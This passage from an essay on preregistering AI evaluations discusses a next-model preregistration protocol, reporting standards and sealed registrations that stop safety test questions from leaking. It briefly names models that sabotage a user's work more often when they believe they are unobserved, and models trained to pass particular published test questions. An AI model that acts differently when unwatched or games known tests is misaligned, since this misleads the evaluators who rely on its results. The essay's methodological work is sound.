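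The food-log task also has a low bar of 53%, which a model guessing at random would reach on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this bar to detect small shifts, and note that a result would be statistically significant only at 59%. Only two of the 184 valid results reached 59%. Most of the "hacks" in this task were therefore too small to report as significant, and they probably disappeared on the next model because they were mostly noise. The protocol is supposed to catch noise too, but the task provides little evidence about what happens to a configuration that strongly biases a model.

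The preregistered part of the study is smaller than the table suggests. The first qualifying model was xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration. Thomas and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.4. Seven configurations had given false results on GPT-5.4, and only one did so again on Grok. However, GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models. They added it later for completeness and write that this does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but it determines which seven configurations they counted. The choice made their protocol look worse. If they had used GPT-5.3, which came out two days before GPT-5.4, they would have counted five false results, none of which recurred on Grok. With so few cases, finding that six out of seven false results did not recur is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

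A safeguard that blocked every result would also block the false ones. To test for this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food logs so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second run of the same model did.

### Blindness that readers can check

In the GPT-5.4 study, readers had to trust the researchers that nobody had looked at the real rates. When a test is preregistered for a model that does not yet exist, readers need only compare two public dates, the registration date and the model's release date. A researcher can't tune her prompts to a model she can't run, so her prediction is a priori by the definitions used here.

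The guarantee is incomplete because a company's staff, and outside testers with early access, can run a model before its release. A developer that wanted to use the protocol would have to register before training its own model, or use other companies' models.

Waiting for a newer model without preregistering would not give the same protection, because a researcher could still search for configurations that give false results. Five combinations of task and configuration gave false results on Grok 4.20, and four of the six new models could still be manipulated in at least one task.

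The researcher also decides which models qualify, and she may choose a narrow set because related models tend to share weaknesses. The published results include two pairs of consecutive releases from the same company. Within those pairs, 7 of 11 false results recurred, compared with 11 of 56 between models from different companies. These numbers are small and the pattern emerged only afterwards, but it supports the advice of Thomas and colleagues to include several companies. When they analysed each company's models separately, the protocol still blocked at least half of the false results. It blocked at least 60% when they assumed the researcher would register either the configuration with the most extreme result or the one that had worked most often.

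She could also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Suppose she registers five configurations, each with a 27% chance of giving a false result again. If the chances are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one will do so. Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects all preregistration and that registries already limit it. AsPredicted, the registry they used, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. Neither measure would stop someone who spread her plans across several registries and colleagues.

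A more basic limit is that the protocol suits general claims, such as "models sabotage more often when they believe nobody is watching", better than claims about a single model. In both tasks, the model was a tool for testing claims about reviews or diets, so a true finding should hold with a different model. In a safety evaluation, the claim is often about the model itself. If one model sabotages its user's work in 12% of tests and the next never does, the first result may have been an artefact, or the second model may be better behaved.

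### Fixing the rest of the experiment

Vaccaro argues for preregistering all experiments that treat AI agents as participants, and provides a template. The table gives its main requirements.

| Part of the experiment | What the researcher registers | What she could otherwise do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The exact version and, for a model reached over the internet, the date of access | Report only the models that show the effect |
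| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including any examples | Reword them until the effect appears |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, length limits and number of retries | Rerun until the answers look right |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals and unreadable answers | Drop the inconvenient ones |
| Analysis | The main outcome, the statistical test, and the instructions for any AI grader | Choose the most favourable measure |
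| Pilot work | How many prompts and models she has already tried | Present the winner of a long search as her first idea |

The disclosure in the last row is Vaccaro's answer to researchers who search first and register afterwards. She accepts that it relies on honesty, although a false statement in a public record is riskier for the researcher than silence. Registering for the next model makes the disclosure less important, since the earlier search can't have included that model. The two proposals conflict on one point, because nobody can give the exact version of an unreleased model. The registration must instead give a rule for choosing the model, and Thomas and colleagues recommend making that rule precise enough for a stranger to apply.

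Critics object that many of the field's most important findings came from unplanned exploration, which a fixed plan might discourage. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory and test the interesting ones in a new registered study. A plan can also contain branches, such as using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes registering in two parts, the first before training, because choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive.

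This answers most of the objection, since AI researchers can run a follow-up far more cheaply than psychologists can. A researcher still sometimes has to report an analysis that she has since realised was not the best. Vaccaro accepts this drawback, and allows departures from the plan if the researcher discloses and justifies them.

### What reporting standards ask for

Preregistration helps readers only if they can find it, which depends partly on what evaluation reports contain. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that gathers published test scores and records what is missing from them. Its framework lists preregistration among the items that should accompany an evaluation. However, the system draws mainly on what developers and benchmark authors have already published, so it leaves preregistrations to outside registries and provides a field for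 linking to them.

That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This probably overstates the problem, because the system collects most of its data automatically and may have no source for that field. Another field that depends on voluntary disclosure was also empty for every benchmark. The basic settings that Vaccaro wants researchers to register provide better evidence. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 93.9% lacked the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and 95.6% lacked the limit on answer length. Without these settings, a reader could not check the results against a registered plan, even if one existed.

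*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, a report must also state whether the developer registered these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In an invented example, a developer tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that AI raises novices' success rate by 30 percentage points.

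The STREAM item applies at the stage when a developer has the most to gain from flexibility. A company that has already announced a release date can find reasons why a worrying score does not matter, and a threshold set in advance makes those reasons harder to accept. But the developer only has to state whether it registered its criteria, so a report stating that it had not might still get full credit. STREAM also asks for a prediction of how the model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, which outsiders could later compare with the outcome.

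The evidence on how far companies' system cards meet such standards is mostly qualitative. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in which evaluators register a plan and later document every departure from it. They found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contained very little about why the companies had chosen their tests or whether the companies had run others without reporting them. OpenAI's registered forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that a developer can do more. Academic publishing creates little pressure to preregister. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report that AI venues do not require preregistration, and that the few initiatives to improve reproducibility, including preregistration workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, attracted few submissions.

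A yes-or-no reporting item on preregistration can also hide whether the researchers registered before they saw the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, has a public registration and lists its deviations from it, which is more than most such papers do. It dates the registration to before the preprint appeared, but the researchers could still have seen the data first. A useful reporting item would therefore require the dates of both registration and first access to the data.

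### When models change faster than plans

A registered protocol can become outdated before anyone uses it, because developers retire models and sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A protocol registered for the next release benefits from this turnover, since each new model provides a fresh test. Starting on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next model from any of the four companies in the study. She could have waited up to 98 days for one from OpenAI.

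An old procedure can still fail on new models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash produced no usable results on the food logs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced usable results under only seven of the 11 configurations. Thomas and colleagues had registered a rule to discard a model's results if more than half of its answers are invalid. Without such a rule, a researcher could decide after seeing the answers whether a model had failed to follow the format or had just performed worse than she hoped.

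The problem is harder for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a harness built for an old model may hide what a new one can do. An evaluator could register two tests, the first using the old harness unchanged. For the second, she would spend a fixed time, say 40 hours, adapting the harness on separate development tasks. The plan would fix the procedure for adapting the harness but leave the details open, much like the branches in Vaccaro's template.

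### Sealing a safety test

Publishing a safety test in advance creates a different risk, because the developer can train the model to pass it. Such training can do some good, for example if a public plan to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks leads a company to make its model refuse such requests in general. It is a problem when the model learns the particular test questions and behaves as before on others, which is the leakage problem of public benchmarks.

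Much of a plan can be public without this risk. An evaluator can announce her hypothesis, sample size, statistical test and threshold while keeping the questions secret. She then has to prove later that she did not replace the questions after seeing the model's answers. A *sealed registration* does this in five steps:

1. She puts the questions, grading instructions and any secret predictions in one file and adds a long random string of characters.
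2. She computes the file's hash, which serves as its fingerprint.
3. She publishes the hash with the public part of her plan, before the model's release.
4. After the release, she runs the test.
5. She publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches.

The random string prevents anyone from guessing the forecast from its hash. If the file contained only a forecast in whole percentages, a developer could hash all 101 possible forecasts and see which one matched. With the random string, there are far too many possible files to try.

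The hash doesn't force the evaluator to publish the file. She could seal ten forecasts and reveal only the best, or quietly abandon a test whose result embarrassed her. A *time-locked registration* removes that choice. She deposits the full file with a registry, which publishes it on a fixed date, as the Open Science Framework does after an embargo. Registering with a third party, an option in STREAM, also solves the problem, and it works for material on biological weapons that should never become public.

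| Form of registration | Who can read the questions beforehand | What happens if the evaluator dislikes the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Everyone, including the developer | Readers can see that a planned test is missing |
| Published hash | Only the evaluator | She can leave the file sealed, and readers see only an unexplained code |
| Embargoed deposit | The evaluator and the registry | The registry publishes the plan anyway |
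| Deposit with a government institute | The evaluator and the institute | The institute knows, but the public learns of it only if the institute speaks |

An evaluator can combine these forms by publishing a hash immediately and depositing the file under embargo. She should also number her registrations and state how many she has made, so that readers can ask about any she never makes public.

Few evaluators seem to use such methods. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* says that researchers and standards bodies increasingly ask for advance commitments, but that adoption of the technical means to check them is "close to zero". The developer of a tool for sealing evaluation claims wrote the paper and has an interest in the matter, but the empty field in Evaluation Cards is consistent with low adoption.

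Sealing protects a test only until its first use. The company that runs the model then receives the questions, and once the evaluator makes the file public, every later developer can train on them. The evaluator could write more questions than one test needs, divide them at random into several sets, seal each set separately, and open one for each new model.
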